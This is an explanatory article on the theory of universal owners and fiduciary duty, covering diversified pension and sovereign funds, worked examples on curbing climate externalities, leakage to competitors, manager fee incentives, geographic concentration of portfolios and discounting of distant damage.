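# Universal owners and the fiduciary duty to reduce systemic risk, from pension funds to stewards of AI

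## Fiduciaries, diversified portfolios and universal owners

A universal owner is a long-term investor whose holdings are so broad that they approximate the whole economy. The usual examples are large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. When one company in such a portfolio damages others, the investor can bear much of the damage through its other holdings. Since the 1990s, some economists, lawyers and investment professionals have therefore argued that the people who run these funds are allowed, and perhaps required, to act to reduce dangers to the economy as a whole. Critics answer that the funds have little incentive to act, that the law does not support the argument, or that the tools available to investors have little effect. Most of the debate has concerned climate change, but some advocates also count artificial intelligence among the dangers.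 The reasoning also raises the question of whether a body that might one day control advanced AI on behalf of all humanity would owe the same duty.

The New York State Common Retirement Fund, for example, pays the pensions of public employees in New York. According to Blarkad's *New York State Common Retirement Fund* (2026), a summary of the fund's regulatory filing, it held 3,132 positions worth about $72 billion on 31 March 2026. These included Exxon Mobil, Chevron, and two of the country's largest sellers of food, Walmart and Costco. Equibles' *New York State Common Retirement Fund* (2026) compares the fund's American shares with the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand of the largest US companies, and finds that they differ by only about 12 percent of their value. A portfolio that close to the index almost certainly holds the big food and drink producers too.

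Burning oil warms the climate, and heat and drought raise costs for the firms that grow, process and sell food. Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, credits the legal scholar Madison Condon with this example of oil majors and food conglomerates. New York's retirees have a stake in both. If Exxon earns an extra dollar by pumping more oil, they gain a fraction of that dollar and lose a fraction of whatever the extra oil costs the food companies. Their loss could exceed their gain.

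### Who acts for whom

The trustee of a pension fund is a fiduciary, someone who manages power or property for others and is legally bound to serve their interests. Those others, here the members of the pension scheme, are called beneficiaries. The duty of loyalty requires the fiduciary to act only for the beneficiaries and for the purposes of the arrangement, so a trustee who steered the fund's money into a friend's company would breach it. The duty of prudence requires the care and skill that a careful person would use in the same role. It would be breached by a trustee who bought the same shares in good faith but never looked at the company's accounts.

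A pension fund is also an asset owner, an institution that holds investments for its own beneficiaries. Most asset owners hand at least part of the investing to an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money for a fee. BlackRock and Vanguard are the best known asset managers. Much of what they sell is index funds, which hold the shares on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's market value, and don't try to pick the best performers.

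Stewardship is an investor's use of votes, talks with companies and public advocacy to influence how companies behave. Owners and managers often share this work. Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) does its stewardship through the outside managers it hires (GPIF, 2025), and its *Stewardship Activities Report* (2026) refers readers to those managers' voting results.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on others, and that its producer neither pays for nor gets paid for. The costs of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, are unusually visible. In a letter published by a US Senate committee, one water utility, American Water (2024), projected about $1 billion of PFAS-related investment over five years. A fund that holds both chemical makers and water utilities has a stake in both the source of the pollution and its cleanup. But in the same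 letter, the company warned that the work would be expensive for customers. To the extent that households pay for it through their water bills, the harm does not reach the utility's shareholders, and an investor who looked only at the portfolio would miss it.

### What diversification leaves behind

Investors usually protect themselves against trouble at one company by owning many. How well this works depends on how closely the holdings' returns move together. To calculate the effect, suppose a portfolio has n holdings of equal size, each with the same volatility s (the standard deviation of its yearly return). Every pair of holdings has the same correlation r, which is 0 when their returns are unrelated and 1 when they move exactly together.

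Variance is volatility squared. Every holding has a weight of 1/n, so the holdings' own variances together contribute s²/n. There are also n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different holdings, each of which contributes rs²/n², and together they come to rs²(1 − 1/n). Adding the two parts gives

portfolio variance = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Only the second term in the bracket shrinks as n grows. The figures below are for a volatility of 30 percent and a correlation of 0.25.

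| Number of equal holdings | Portfolio volatility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 23.7% |
| 10 | 17.1% |
| 100 | 15.2% |
| 7,100 | 15.0% |

Ten holdings already provide most of the benefit of diversification. With a hundred, about 97 percent of the remaining variance comes from the holdings' shared movement, and adding more cannot bring volatility below 15 percent. Real holdings are unequal, and their correlations tend to rise in a crash, so this floor is likely to be higher then.

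Variance measures how far returns swing around their average. A harm that makes every company a little poorer each year lowers the average itself, and diversification can't offset that. If each holding loses half a percentage point of expected return, so does the portfolio, whether it has two holdings or seven thousand. Much of what worries universal owners is harm of this kind. The variance formula therefore captures only part of their case, although people often cite diversification theory as if it were the whole case.

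Systematic risk is the part of investment risk that affects the whole market and that diversification cannot remove. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as finance, the climate or the economy, fails or is badly damaged. An unexpected rise in interest rates is systematic but not systemic, because it lowers most share prices without badly damaging the system. Conversely, the collapse of a fishery could ruin a coastal people who own no shares and sell to no listed company, while barely affecting share prices. The universal-owner argument depends on a link between the two kinds of risk, because its reason for investors to prevent systemic damage is that the damage will reduce market returns.

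Investors tend to call the market-wide part of their returns "beta", and Gosling quotes Jon Lukomnik and James Hawley, who call efforts to improve it "beta activism". As Gosling points out, the name makes little sense, since beta measures how an investment moves relative to the market and the market's own beta is always 1. The activists must mean making the whole market less risky, or improving its return for the risk taken. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon calls much the same aim "systematic stewardship", which is more exact.

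### Where the idea came from

*Pension Funds as Universal Owners* (Urwin, 2011) traces the first use of the term "universal owner" to *Watching the watchers* (1996), by Robert Monks, a shareholder activist, and Nell Minow, a writer on corporate governance. The book revised one they had published in 1995 and added a chapter, so the term may be a year older than its usual date.

James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed most of the theory of universal owners, starting from a change in who owned American companies. Early in the twentieth century, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had described firms whose owners no longer controlled them. From the 1970s on, share ownership became concentrated again, this time in pension funds and mutual funds. *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (Hawley and Williams 1997) reported that by the 1990s fiduciaries owned more than half the equity of the 1,000 largest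 corporations. *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (Hawley and Williams 2000) argued that diversification on this scale had turned such institutions into universal owners.

In an article of the same year, which Gosling quotes, they concluded that a universal owner loses money when the economy works less well than it could and gains when the economy improves, so it should see itself as shaping the economic environment as well as being affected by it. Their motive is financial. Gosling separates it from the view that investors should also serve their shareholders' moral preferences, as the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales propose. A universal owner in the strict sense would press an oil company to cut emissions only if doing so would make its beneficiaries richer.

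For a decade the idea stayed largely in universities. Urwin, then at the consultancy Towers Watson, found few funds that promoted it. Short-term targets and career worries held some back, and others thought it too academic, with a financial case that was hard to express and validate. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Universal Owners* dates its wider spread to 2010 and 2011, when a United Nations finance initiative published on the subject. Urwin reproduces the discussion's first large estimates, from the data firm Trucost and the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network with UN backing. They put the external environmental costs of the 3,000 largest listed companies at about $2.15 trillion in 2008, nearly 7 percent of the companies' revenue. Greenhouse gases made up two thirds of the total, at an assumed cost of $85 a ton, so a different carbon price would change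 it substantially. The figure covers costs to the whole world and doesn't show how much of them shareholders bear.

### What makes an owner universal

Urwin defines a universal owner as a large institution that invests for the long term, diversifies widely across industries and asset classes, and adapts its strategy to that position. Breadth matters because harm caused by one holding can affect another. A long horizon matters because many harms develop slowly, and an investor who plans to sell next year can leave them to the buyer. Size doesn't increase the harm per dollar invested, but a large owner can get a company's attention, and its share of any improvement may be big enough to cover the cost of seeking it.

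It seems better to leave out the last clause of the definition, which is about conduct. A fund that owns the whole market suffers the losses even if it ignores the fact that it does. And if a fund had to act on the theory to count as a universal owner, there would be no point in asking whether universal owners should act on it.

A second difficulty is deciding who counts as a universal owner. Writers often apply the term to BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the big three index fund managers. Quigley (2019) argues in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* that these firms are service providers, and that the universal owners are the pension funds, endowments and sovereign wealth funds whose money they invest. Quigley proposes calling large diversified managers "universal managers" instead. The distinction matters to Quigley because the managers' incentives discourage them from addressing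 climate change and other catastrophic risks, so the owners end up financing conduct that harms the owners themselves.

### The definition applied

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, comes closest to being a pure universal owner. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value* (2026) puts its value at 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026. Shares made up 72 percent of that and bonds most of the rest. The fund had stakes in about 7,100 companies and owned, on average, 1.5 percent of every listed company in the world. Its rules bar it from holding more than 10 percent of any one company, except real estate companies. The fund meets the tests of breadth and size, and there is little doubt that it also has a long horizon, since the mandate in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Annual report 2025* calls for the highest possible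 long-term return within limits set by the finance ministry.

The same fund illustrates how a few holdings can lower returns on the rest. Docherty (2024), in *Universal ownership*, estimated for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis that the externalities of five companies in the fund's portfolio reduced its performance by about 0.36 percent. The calculation uses a mid-range figure from the academic literature for the cost of the harm. Docherty presents it as a proof of concept, and it supports little more than that.

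Hawley (2011) observes in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics* that some sovereign wealth funds, including Norway's, have no fiduciary obligations as such, although their mandates and practices closely resemble those of funds that do. A universal owner is therefore not always a fiduciary in the strict sense, and if it isn't, any duty it has must come from its mandate.

GPIF is more clearly a pension fund than the Norwegian fund, but its investments are less evenly spread across the world. According to the figures in GPIF (2026), Japan's pension reserves, nearly all of which GPIF manages, came to about ¥320 trillion at the end of June 2026. They were divided almost equally between Japanese shares, Japanese bonds, foreign shares and foreign bonds. About half the money is therefore in Japan, compared with about 6 percent of the Norwegian fund's, so a disaster confined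 to Japan would matter far more to GPIF. GPIF's *ESG Report 2023* nonetheless describes the fund as a universal owner, and as a "cross-generational investor" that manages money for people who will retire decades from now.

An index-fund manager's holdings seem an even better fit, but the gains and losses on them belong to its clients. In *The New Permanent Universal Owners*, Fichtner and Heemskerk (2020) apply the title to BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street because they are invested indefinitely in thousands of firms and sell only when an index changes. A manager that charges, for example, 0.05 percent a year collects an extra 50 cents a year when it makes a client $1,000 richer.

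Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, add that such a firm runs many portfolios for different clients and owes duties to each client. A campaign that hurt oil shares to help everything else might benefit clients in a whole-market fund and harm those in an energy fund. On this evidence, Quigley's distinction is right, since index managers invest as broadly as universal owners but lack their stake. But Kahan and Rock think the big asset owners aren't fully universal owners either, because pension funds such as California's CalPERS typically keep separate pools for separate groups of beneficiaries, and what helps one pool may hurt another. An essay in Phenomenal World (2021) also raises the question of whether the owner is the pension fund or the households whose savings it holds.

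A small pension scheme with £50 million in a global index fund has nearly the breadth of the Norwegian fund and may have obligations that run for sixty years. It suffers the same percentage loss from any harm to the world economy, but it is far smaller. If a campaign raised the value of every listed company by 0.1%, the scheme would gain £50,000, which might not cover one analyst's salary, while Norway's shares would gain about 16 billion kroner. The sensible course for the scheme is to let Norway do the work and benefit for nothing, and Urwin lists such free-riding among the expected effects. ShareAction's *Universal Ownership* is a guide for charities and universities, written on the view that smaller owners can also use the idea. These owners are certainly exposed to harm to the world economy, but whether they can do anything about it at a sensible cost is a separate question, which the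 word "universal" tends to obscure.

The analysis of Norway changes again if the owner is the nation and the fund is only one of its assets. The fund invests the state's oil and gas revenues and pays for about a quarter of the national budget, as Shepparton News reported in January 2026. It holds only foreign assets, which diversifies Norwegian wealth away from oil. In the first half of 2026 the government paid a net 94 billion kroner into the fund, while the fund returned 1,753 billion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management, so the fund now depends far more on world markets than on new oil money. But the country still has oil and gas to sell. A faster end to fossil fuels could be good for the fund's 7,100 companies and bad for the Norwegian treasury, and a manager who looks only at the fund will miss the harm to the treasury. Every real portfolio is narrower than the economy its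 beneficiaries live in, and Norway's remaining oil and gas are a large omission.

### The argument in five premises

A group of pension funds, endowments and researchers met in Cambridge in October 2021 and made the case in a few paragraphs. *The Cambridge Principles* (2021), published by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), starts with diversification, turns to the costs that companies impose on others, and ends with the claim that universal owners best satisfy their legal duties by preserving the health of the whole economy. The full argument needs five premises to conclude that those who run a universal owner must act against such harms.

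1. **Breadth.** The owner holds a slice of the whole economy. For the largest funds this is roughly true, with the gaps that Norway and Japan illustrate.

2. **Exposure.** Harms that firms impose on others return as losses to its beneficiaries. Sometimes the cost comes back to the company that caused it: after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, Urwin notes, the market's estimate of the damage peaked at around half of BP's value. The argument depends more on the costs that reach other holdings, through insurance premiums, taxes, dearer supplies and physical damage. GPIF's *ESG Report 2023* has this route in mind when it warns that a few companies can lift their own share prices in ways that severely damage the whole portfolio.

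3. **No escape.** Diversification cannot remove those losses. *Universal Ownership in Practice* (2020) applies this to climate change, inequality and pandemics, and infers that an owner can protect itself only by changing what happens in the real economy.

4. **Net gain.** The owner can reduce the harm at less cost to its beneficiaries than the harm itself. This premise contains the two tests that Gosling sets: reaching the goal must improve the portfolio's returns for the risk it bears, and investors must be able to bring the goal about. It also brings in portfolio primacy, the view that a diversified investor should maximize the value of its whole portfolio even at the expense of single companies. An investor who can sidestep the harm seldom faces that choice. As *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* argues, for such an investor a more valuable portfolio almost always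 means more valuable firms.

5. **Duty.** A fiduciary must take such steps. Kazuto Uchida, the president of Japan's fund, speaks in these terms in a statement from GPIF, calling it "our duty" to secure long-term returns by reducing sustainability-related risks. A weaker version says only that a fiduciary may take them. The first four premises could all be true and leave open which version the law supports, because they describe what would make the beneficiaries better off, and the law does not require a trustee to do everything that would.

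## When it pays an owner of the whole market to curb a harm

The fourth premise is that an owner can reduce a harm for less than the harm costs the owner's beneficiaries. This depends on the amounts of money involved, so it can be true for some companies but not others.

Suppose a fund persuades a company to cut back a harmful activity. Let C be the value that the company loses, and let H be the damage to all other companies that the cutback would prevent if competitors did nothing. Competitors may well do something, though. Leakage, written L, is the share of the harm reduction that is undone because they expand the activity themselves. If the fund owns a fraction a of the company and a fraction b of all the others, and spends k on the campaign, then

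gain to the fund = b(1 − L)H − aC − k.

The campaign pays when this is above zero. For a fund that owns the same fraction of everything, a and b are equal and the condition becomes (1 − L)H > C + k/a. The size of the stake then affects only k/a.

Few funds are that evenly spread. Kahan and Rock note that American institutions typically own a larger fraction of American companies than of foreign ones. To break even, an institution that owns 6 percent of a Texan oil producer and 3 percent of the companies harmed by the producer's emissions would have to prevent two dollars of damage for every dollar the producer lost, even if there were no leakage and the campaign cost nothing. Damage to households counts toward H only where it ends up hurting companies.

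The economists Robert Hansen and John Lott published an early mathematical model of the idea in 1996. In it, shareholders who own the same diversified portfolio want every company's managers to maximize the value of that portfolio, so the managers take account of the damage they do to other companies. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, examines the model's strict assumptions. Managers do exactly what the owners want, and nobody gives up diversification to take over a company, even though doing so would be profitable. If curbing harm to other companies has lowered a company's share price by 20 percent, a buyer who gains control at that price and restores the old policy makes 25 percent. To address this problem, Hansen and Lott suggested either an economy owned by large institutions such as pension funds, under rules that keep them diversified, or outright government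 ownership.

By the same reasoning, common owners have a motive to restrict competition. In an example from Kahan and Rock, an airline cuts capacity on some routes, which lets competing airlines with the same owners raise their fares. The owners gain at the passengers' expense. A campaign that meets the condition is therefore profitable for the owner but may not benefit anyone else.

### Condon's two oil companies

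Madison Condon quantified the argument in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). In Condon's example, BlackRock makes Exxon Mobil and Chevron cut their emissions by 40 percent, and both share prices fall by 20 percent. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on the two holdings. The cut removes 1 percent of annual industrial emissions, which prevents damage worth $9.7 billion in present value to BlackRock's portfolio. The net gain is $3.4 billion, counting only the value of investments.

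Condon was trying to explain why institutional investors campaign on climate change. As Rose points out, the article does not recommend the practice and gives several reasons why it might not be good for society. Later writers have used the argument less cautiously.

Condon simply assumes that the shares fall by 20 percent, and the result is sensitive to that figure. A loss of $6.3 billion from a 20 percent fall implies a combined stake of $31.5 billion. With a stake that size, the gain disappears if the shares fall by 31 percent. If they fell by 40 percent, the same percentage as emissions, the portfolio would end up $2.9 billion worse off.

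The emissions figures are just as uncertain. Kahan and Rock put Exxon's share of annual global emissions at 2.1 percent and Chevron's at 1.4 percent. With those shares, a 40 percent cut would remove 1.4 percent of global emissions, compared with Condon's 1 percent. Gordon (2021), in *Systematic Stewardship*, puts Exxon's share at about 1 percent. If the benefit is proportional to the emissions avoided, Kahan and Rock's shares would raise the net gain to about $7.3 billion, while Gordon's figure, with Chevron's share scaled down to match, would reduce it to almost nothing. The $9.7 billion figure also depends on a model by the economist William Nordhaus that links emissions to world economic output, and another model would give a different result. The example shows that a gain is possible but can't establish its size.

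### When competitors fill the gap

Kahan and Rock raise a different objection, that Condon's example assumes nobody pumps more oil when Exxon and Chevron pump less. If other producers replace a share L of the cut, and Condon's other figures are unchanged, the net gain in billions of dollars is 9.7(1 − L) − 6.3.

| Leakage | Damage avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9.70 billion | $3.40 billion |
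| 20% | $7.76 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 35% | $6.31 billion | about zero |
| 50% | $4.85 billion | −$1.45 billion |
| 100% | none | −$6.30 billion |

Leakage of a little over a third is enough to wipe out the gain. Kahan and Rock cite an estimate of around 50 percent from Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus's 2018 study of constraints on American fossil fuel production. At that rate the campaign loses about $1.45 billion.

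How much of an emissions cut leaks to other companies depends on how the cut is made. Exxon could sell some of its oil fields, as Shell did when it sold its holdings in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico to ConocoPhillips. The buyer's emissions then rise by about as much as the seller's fall, and total emissions go up if the buyer is a dirtier operator.

Exxon could instead keep its fields and produce less from them. If its oil is cheaper to extract than its competitors' oil, they would need a higher price to replace it profitably. The price would rise, they would replace some of the lost oil, and total production would fall by less than Exxon's cut. But Saudi Arabia might keep the price unchanged by pumping the whole missing amount, and Exxon's shareholders would then give up profit with no benefit to the climate. The same could happen with any product that competitors can supply,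 including AI systems.

Many of these competitors are out of reach for a universal owner. States own Saudi Aramco and several other giants, and Kahan and Rock count about 9,000 independent producers in the United States, which supply 83 percent of the country's oil. The 83 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tax code defines an independent by how much it refines and sells at retail, not by who owns it. A large listed driller with no refineries can qualify, and an index fund may well own part of it.

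This matters because when business moves to another company in its portfolio, an owner still suffers the climate damage but keeps part of the profit. At 50 percent leakage, BlackRock's portfolio would break even if its other oil holdings gained $1.45 billion from extra sales and higher prices, equal to 23 percent of what it lost on Exxon and Chevron. Higher oil prices would also hurt the airlines, hauliers and chemical makers it owns. If competitors don't replace the oil, some customers have to go without, and a portfolio that mirrors the economy includes many of them. Condon's calculation leaves out both the gains to other oil companies and the losses to companies that buy oil.

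### Restraint that does not leak

Some changes don't give competitors a chance to take a company's business. In what Kahan and Rock call a trivial example, Exxon fits energy-efficient windows in its offices. If the windows don't pay for themselves, Exxon earns a little less, but it sells as much oil as before, so competitors have no reason to drill more. Companies that operate more cleanly without cutting output generally don't lose business to competitors at first, but they may if they carry the extra costs for long enough.

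The easiest case is a cut that costs the company nothing. Suppose Exxon could cut its emissions 4 percent by dropping projects that barely make money, and the rest of BlackRock's portfolio gained $970 million. C is zero, so the fund needs to know only that the cut does some good and doesn't have to forecast how competitors will respond. Kahan and Rock think universal owners have a clear interest in asking for changes like this. They add that such changes offer far less than the big reductions in Condon's example, and that a well-run company should have made many of them already.

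A rule that binds every producer also prevents leakage, because no competitor is free to expand. But producers outside the law's reach can still expand, so a country that limits its own oil output has much the same trouble as a fund that limits Exxon's. In Erickson and Lazarus's estimate, which was for American policy on leasing land for fossil fuel extraction, about half the reduction leaked.

Pressure on one company may still help bring about a general rule. Gordon describes some campaigners' hope that a big oil producer, once it has accepted a costly restraint, will want the law to impose the same restraint on its rivals. A restraint that loses money by itself might then pay for itself through the law that follows. The hope is reasonable, but a fund that relied on it would be betting on politics, and Condon's numbers don't include the odds that such a law would pass.

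### Giving up return for lower risk

In Condon's example, the cut benefits the investor by raising the portfolio's expected return. Gordon argues separately that a diversified investor can be better off with a lower expected return if systematic risk falls enough.

Suppose a market has a volatility of 15 percent, the floor in the earlier diversification example, and an expected return 5 percentage points a year above that of safe government bonds. The investor then earns a third of a point of extra return for each point of volatility. If stewardship cut volatility to 14.5 percent, an extra return of 4.83 points would keep that ratio the same, so the investor could give up about 0.17 points a year to achieve the cut and be no worse off by this measure. For a $100 billion fund, that is about $170 million a year.

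Gordon's main example is a large bank whose managers want to stay cautious. An activist hedge fund buys shares and presses the bank to take more risk to raise its returns. A shareholder who owned only the bank's shares might side with the activist. But an index fund also owns the companies that would suffer if the bank collapsed, as companies everywhere did after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, so Gordon argues that the fund may do better to vote with the managers.

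A small increase in the risk of a banking crisis can cancel the portfolio's gain from the activist's plan. Suppose the bank makes up 1 percent of the portfolio and the plan would raise the bank's value by 10 percent, adding 0.1 percent to the portfolio. Suppose also that a banking crisis would cut the value of the whole portfolio by 40 percent. If the plan makes a crisis a quarter of a percentage point more likely, it adds an expected loss of 0.1 percent, offsetting the gain. A risk-averse investor would reject the plan at an even smaller increase in risk. Nobody can measure the chance of a crisis to a quarter of a point, so investors have to use judgment when they vote.

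British policy has taken a similar view of what shareholders should do. David Walker's 2009 review of bank governance, which Gordon cites, concluded that institutional investors' failure to rein in the largest banks had helped cause the crisis. The country's first Stewardship Code followed in 2010. Gordon complains that the code never properly explained that diversified investors in particular should care because a big bank's failure damages everything else they own.

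Kahan and Rock accept that Gordon's approach is easier to carry out than Condon's, because the fund only has to vote after an activist has forced the issue, but they insist that the sacrifice is the same in kind. A bank that turns down legal, profitable risks is worth less to its own shareholders, as is an oil company that leaves profitable oil in the ground. Leakage may be smaller with banks, however. Other lenders could take on the risky business, but their failure would do less damage if they are smaller and less connected to the rest of the financial system.

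Climate change fits the argument less neatly, as Gordon concedes, because no single company's emissions could bring on a crisis the way one bank can. Gordon replies that a fund can apply the same policy across a whole industry, and that executives watch what happens to their competitors and adjust. That would help with leakage among listed companies, but it would not affect Saudi Aramco, which the Saudi state controls.

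Gordon is much less keen on the usual shareholder pressure to make one company perform better. If Burger King improves its operations, it will probably take customers from McDonald's, and an index fund owns both, so the fund has spent money to move profit between its own holdings. On this view, a diversified fund should put its limited effort into reducing systematic risk, because the gain does not simply come at another holding's expense.

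### What the manager gets out of it

Nearly all of the $3.4 billion in Condon's example would go to BlackRock's clients. At an illustrative fee of 0.1 percent a year, BlackRock would collect an extra $3.4 million a year for as long as the gain lasted. In a similar calculation about Apple shares, Gordon values a lasting stream of fees at perhaps 20 times its yearly amount. That would make BlackRock's share worth $68 million, or 2 percent of the total, and it would have to pay for the campaign out of that. Rival managers who track the same index could benefit without sharing the cost.

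The fee is so small that other considerations can easily outweigh it. If clients moved $3.4 billion to another firm, that would cancel BlackRock's whole benefit, and investors in its energy funds would have strong reason to leave. Kahan and Rock expect competitors to court such clients by promising to put their interests first. A pension fund is in a better position because the full gain goes to its members, though the people who make its decisions don't personally receive that gain.

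Gordon nevertheless thinks that fees give managers enough reason to work on systematic risk. A crash shrinks the assets on which they charge fees, and voting on proposals that others have drafted costs them little. For a manager with $1 trillion in index funds that charge 0.1 percent, a 40 percent crash would cost $400 million a year in fees. A vote that lowered the chance of such a crash by a quarter of a percentage point would therefore be worth only $1 million a year to the manager, while saving its clients an expected $1 billion. Managers do have an incentive to reduce the risk, but it is a tiny fraction of what their clients have at stake. Rose notes that Gordon himself, writing with John Armour in 2014, had judged index managers' incentives too weak for them to deal with systemic risks by pressing individual companies.

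Weak incentives can also lead a manager to do harm. Rose cites the law professor Jesse Fried, who observed that a manager profits from activism that destroys 1 percent of portfolio value if the publicity brings in 2 percent more client money. A campaign that looks like stewardship may be marketing or an attempt to please politicians, and clients have little way to tell.

Vanguard offers a rough test of how much the fee problem explains. Its funds own the firm, so its interests should be closer to its investors' than those of BlackRock or State Street. Yet Rose reports that in the two years to March 2023 the other two supported twice as many key environmental, social and governance resolutions as Vanguard did. Rose rightly draws no causal conclusion from one firm, but if poor alignment were the main thing holding managers back, one would expect Vanguard to support the most.

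### Would diversified investors want it?

Rose asks what an index fund investor who cared only about money would want the fund's manager to do. Such an investor would support a campaign to curb a harm only if they expected it to raise the portfolio's risk-adjusted value after all costs. They would also have to expect it to raise that value more than other ways of curbing the same harm would, or to add something to them.

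Rose doubts that many campaigns meet even the first condition, partly because of competitors' responses and managers' fees, and partly because of how shareholders control executives. Shareholders link executives' pay to the value of the company they run, which is a cheap way to make them work hard and honestly. If investors weakened that link so that executives could consider the whole portfolio, Rose expects they would lose more through bad management than they saved in reduced harm. A fund therefore has to keep the link and demand something specific that it can check, such as a stated cut in emissions. But company law expects directors to serve their own company, so the more specific the demand, the greater their legal risk in agreeing to it; vague demands avoid this risk but change very little.

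Lack of information is another obstacle. A government can tax pollution if it knows roughly what damage each ton does, and companies will work out for themselves how much to cut. A fund can't levy a tax, so if it tells a company how much to produce, it needs to know both the cost and the benefit of the cut. Condon's example shows how uncertain both can be. Rose cites a count that found BlackRock had 45 stewardship staff worldwide, 21 of them in the United States, where the firm votes at almost all of about 4,000 listed companies.

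Rose concludes that diversified investors would generally not want index managers to direct how companies operate. They might want managers to demand disclosure if the subject clearly affects the portfolio's value and the information is likely to influence customers, other investors or lawmakers. In most cases, Rose thinks they would do better to press for changes in the law. Governments have more tools and expertise, they answer to voters, and directors who obey a law don't breach their duty to the company.

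Most of this criticism is sound, but Rose is too confident about the political alternative. Rose suggests that a measure with a clear payoff and little risk would probably win broad political support anyway. But laws that would benefit the economy as a whole often fail because the few who would lose from them are well organized. Rose replies, correctly, that political failure doesn't make an unprofitable campaign profitable. It does make the second condition easier to meet, because a campaign with a modest net gain is better than nothing if no law is coming. Much of the criticism is also specific to index managers. A large pension fund that owns its assets avoids the problem of fees, but it has the same problems with competitors, executives and poor information.

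One kind of pressure leaves the design of the remedy to lawmakers. A fund could tell its companies to stop spending money to fight laws that would make them pay for the harm they cause others. The fund wouldn't have to work out the right level of oil production, and any law that passed would bind competitors too. Rose is undecided about the idea because corporate lobbying also blocks laws that would damage the portfolio, and an investor can't easily tell which effect is larger. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have generally voted against shareholder proposals to limit companies' political influence.

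## How much of a catastrophe a portfolio registers

Condon's example assumes that BlackRock bears climate damage in proportion to its share of the world economy. The argument's second premise, that such harm comes back to a fund's beneficiaries, requires this to be roughly true. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) checked the assumption against data on what index funds own and found that they bear much less than a proportionate share. Tallarita assumes that fund managers act faithfully for their clients, so the result doesn't depend on the fee problem, and it applies to any pension fund with similar holdings.

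### Harm that misses the shareholders

A multinational can move production to a cooler country or insulate its buildings, but neither step helps the people who live nearby. Small farmers have fewer ways to adapt. Tallarita cites research that smallholders grow 90 percent of Nigeria's rice, wheat, cocoa, cotton and other food crops. No index fund owns those farms, so if drought ruins them, shareholders lose money only indirectly, for example through higher cocoa prices or customers with less to spend.

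This also qualifies the third premise, that diversification is no escape. A fund's companies may still avoid part of the damage by adapting, and people who can't adapt bear the rest. A fund choosing between two remedies has a financial reason to back the one that does more for big companies, even if the other would do more good overall.

Portfolios are also concentrated in rich countries. Tallarita studied BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds (funds that trade on a stock exchange like ordinary shares), which together held $1.4 trillion. Companies incorporated in North America or Europe made up 85 percent of the assets. Because these companies may do business elsewhere, the study also looked at where each company earns its revenue and credited each fund with its portion of that revenue. The table gives the combined share of India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America on each measure.

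| Measure | Share of the four regions |
|---|---|
| World population | 52% |
| World GDP | 15% |
| Revenues behind the 30 funds | 8% |
| Assets of the 30 funds, by country of incorporation | under 3% |

The funds draw about twelve times as much revenue per person from the rest of the world as from these four regions. If their revenues matched world GDP exactly, the ratio would still be six, because people in these regions are poorer, and no choice of index can correct for that.

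Most of the 30 funds track American indexes, but even one that follows companies in both rich and emerging countries gets only 9 percent of its revenues from the four regions.

Tallarita then combined the revenue figures with the economist Richard Tol's estimates of climate damage in each country, and found that the 30 funds bear less than half the damage that a fund matching world GDP would bear. This step is less secure because estimates of where the damage falls differ widely. Tol puts 30 percent of it in Africa and less than 1 percent in the United States, while William Nordhaus puts 3 percent in Africa and 15 percent in the United States. Nordhaus's figures would bring the funds much closer to one matching world GDP, though America's share of the damage would still be below its share of world GDP.

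All these estimates are in money, but much of the harm is not financial. In the projections of a study of climate and mortality that Tallarita cites, rich countries suffer mainly through the cost of adapting and poor countries mainly through deaths. Company revenues reflect adaptation costs far better than they reflect deaths.

### Companies that can ignore an index fund

Even an owner whose portfolio loses value from the damage may be unable to influence the companies that cause it. Tallarita examined who owns the 253 coal, oil and gas companies in the FTSE Global All Cap, an index of about 9,400 companies in 48 countries. The 253 were worth $7.5 trillion, and 61 percent of that value was in companies where an insider, such as a founder or a state, held more than 20 percent of the shares. Another 6 percent was in companies with an insider stake of 5 to 20 percent. Such insiders usually have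 much of their wealth in that one company, so they have little reason to give up its profits for the good of other people's portfolios.

The pattern varies widely by country. In the United States, companies without an insider holding more than 5 percent account for 88 percent of the value, and in Britain for 96 percent. In the Middle East, which supplies a third of the total, every company has an insider holding more than 20 percent. Index funds can therefore press Exxon or BP to cut production, but many of the producers that could replace that oil have an owner who can refuse. Many others have no public shareholders, and listed companies account for only about 30 percent of the emissions of the 224 major fossil fuel producers.

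### Damage a century away

A fund also has to decide what a future loss is worth today. Money it spends now could have earned a return instead, so it discounts future losses. At a discount rate of r, damage of D in n years has a present value of D/(1 + r)ⁿ.

In an example from Tallarita, a fund that owns 1 percent of the economy considers a measure that would avert $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150. The fund's share of the benefit is $10 billion, 127 years after the decision in 2023. The most it would pay is

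at 2 percent: $10 billion / 1.02¹²⁷ = $10 billion / 12.37 = about $809 million

at 7 percent: $10 billion / 1.07¹²⁷ = $10 billion / 5,392 = about $1.9 million.

When researchers asked experts what discount rate society should use, the most common answer was 2 percent. The long-run return on shares is roughly 7 percent. How much the choice between these rates matters depends on how far off the damage is.

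| Year of the averted damage | Worth to the fund at 2% | Worth to the fund at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $8.2 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 2050 | $5.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2100 | $2.2 billion | $55 million |
| 2150 | $809 million | $1.9 million |

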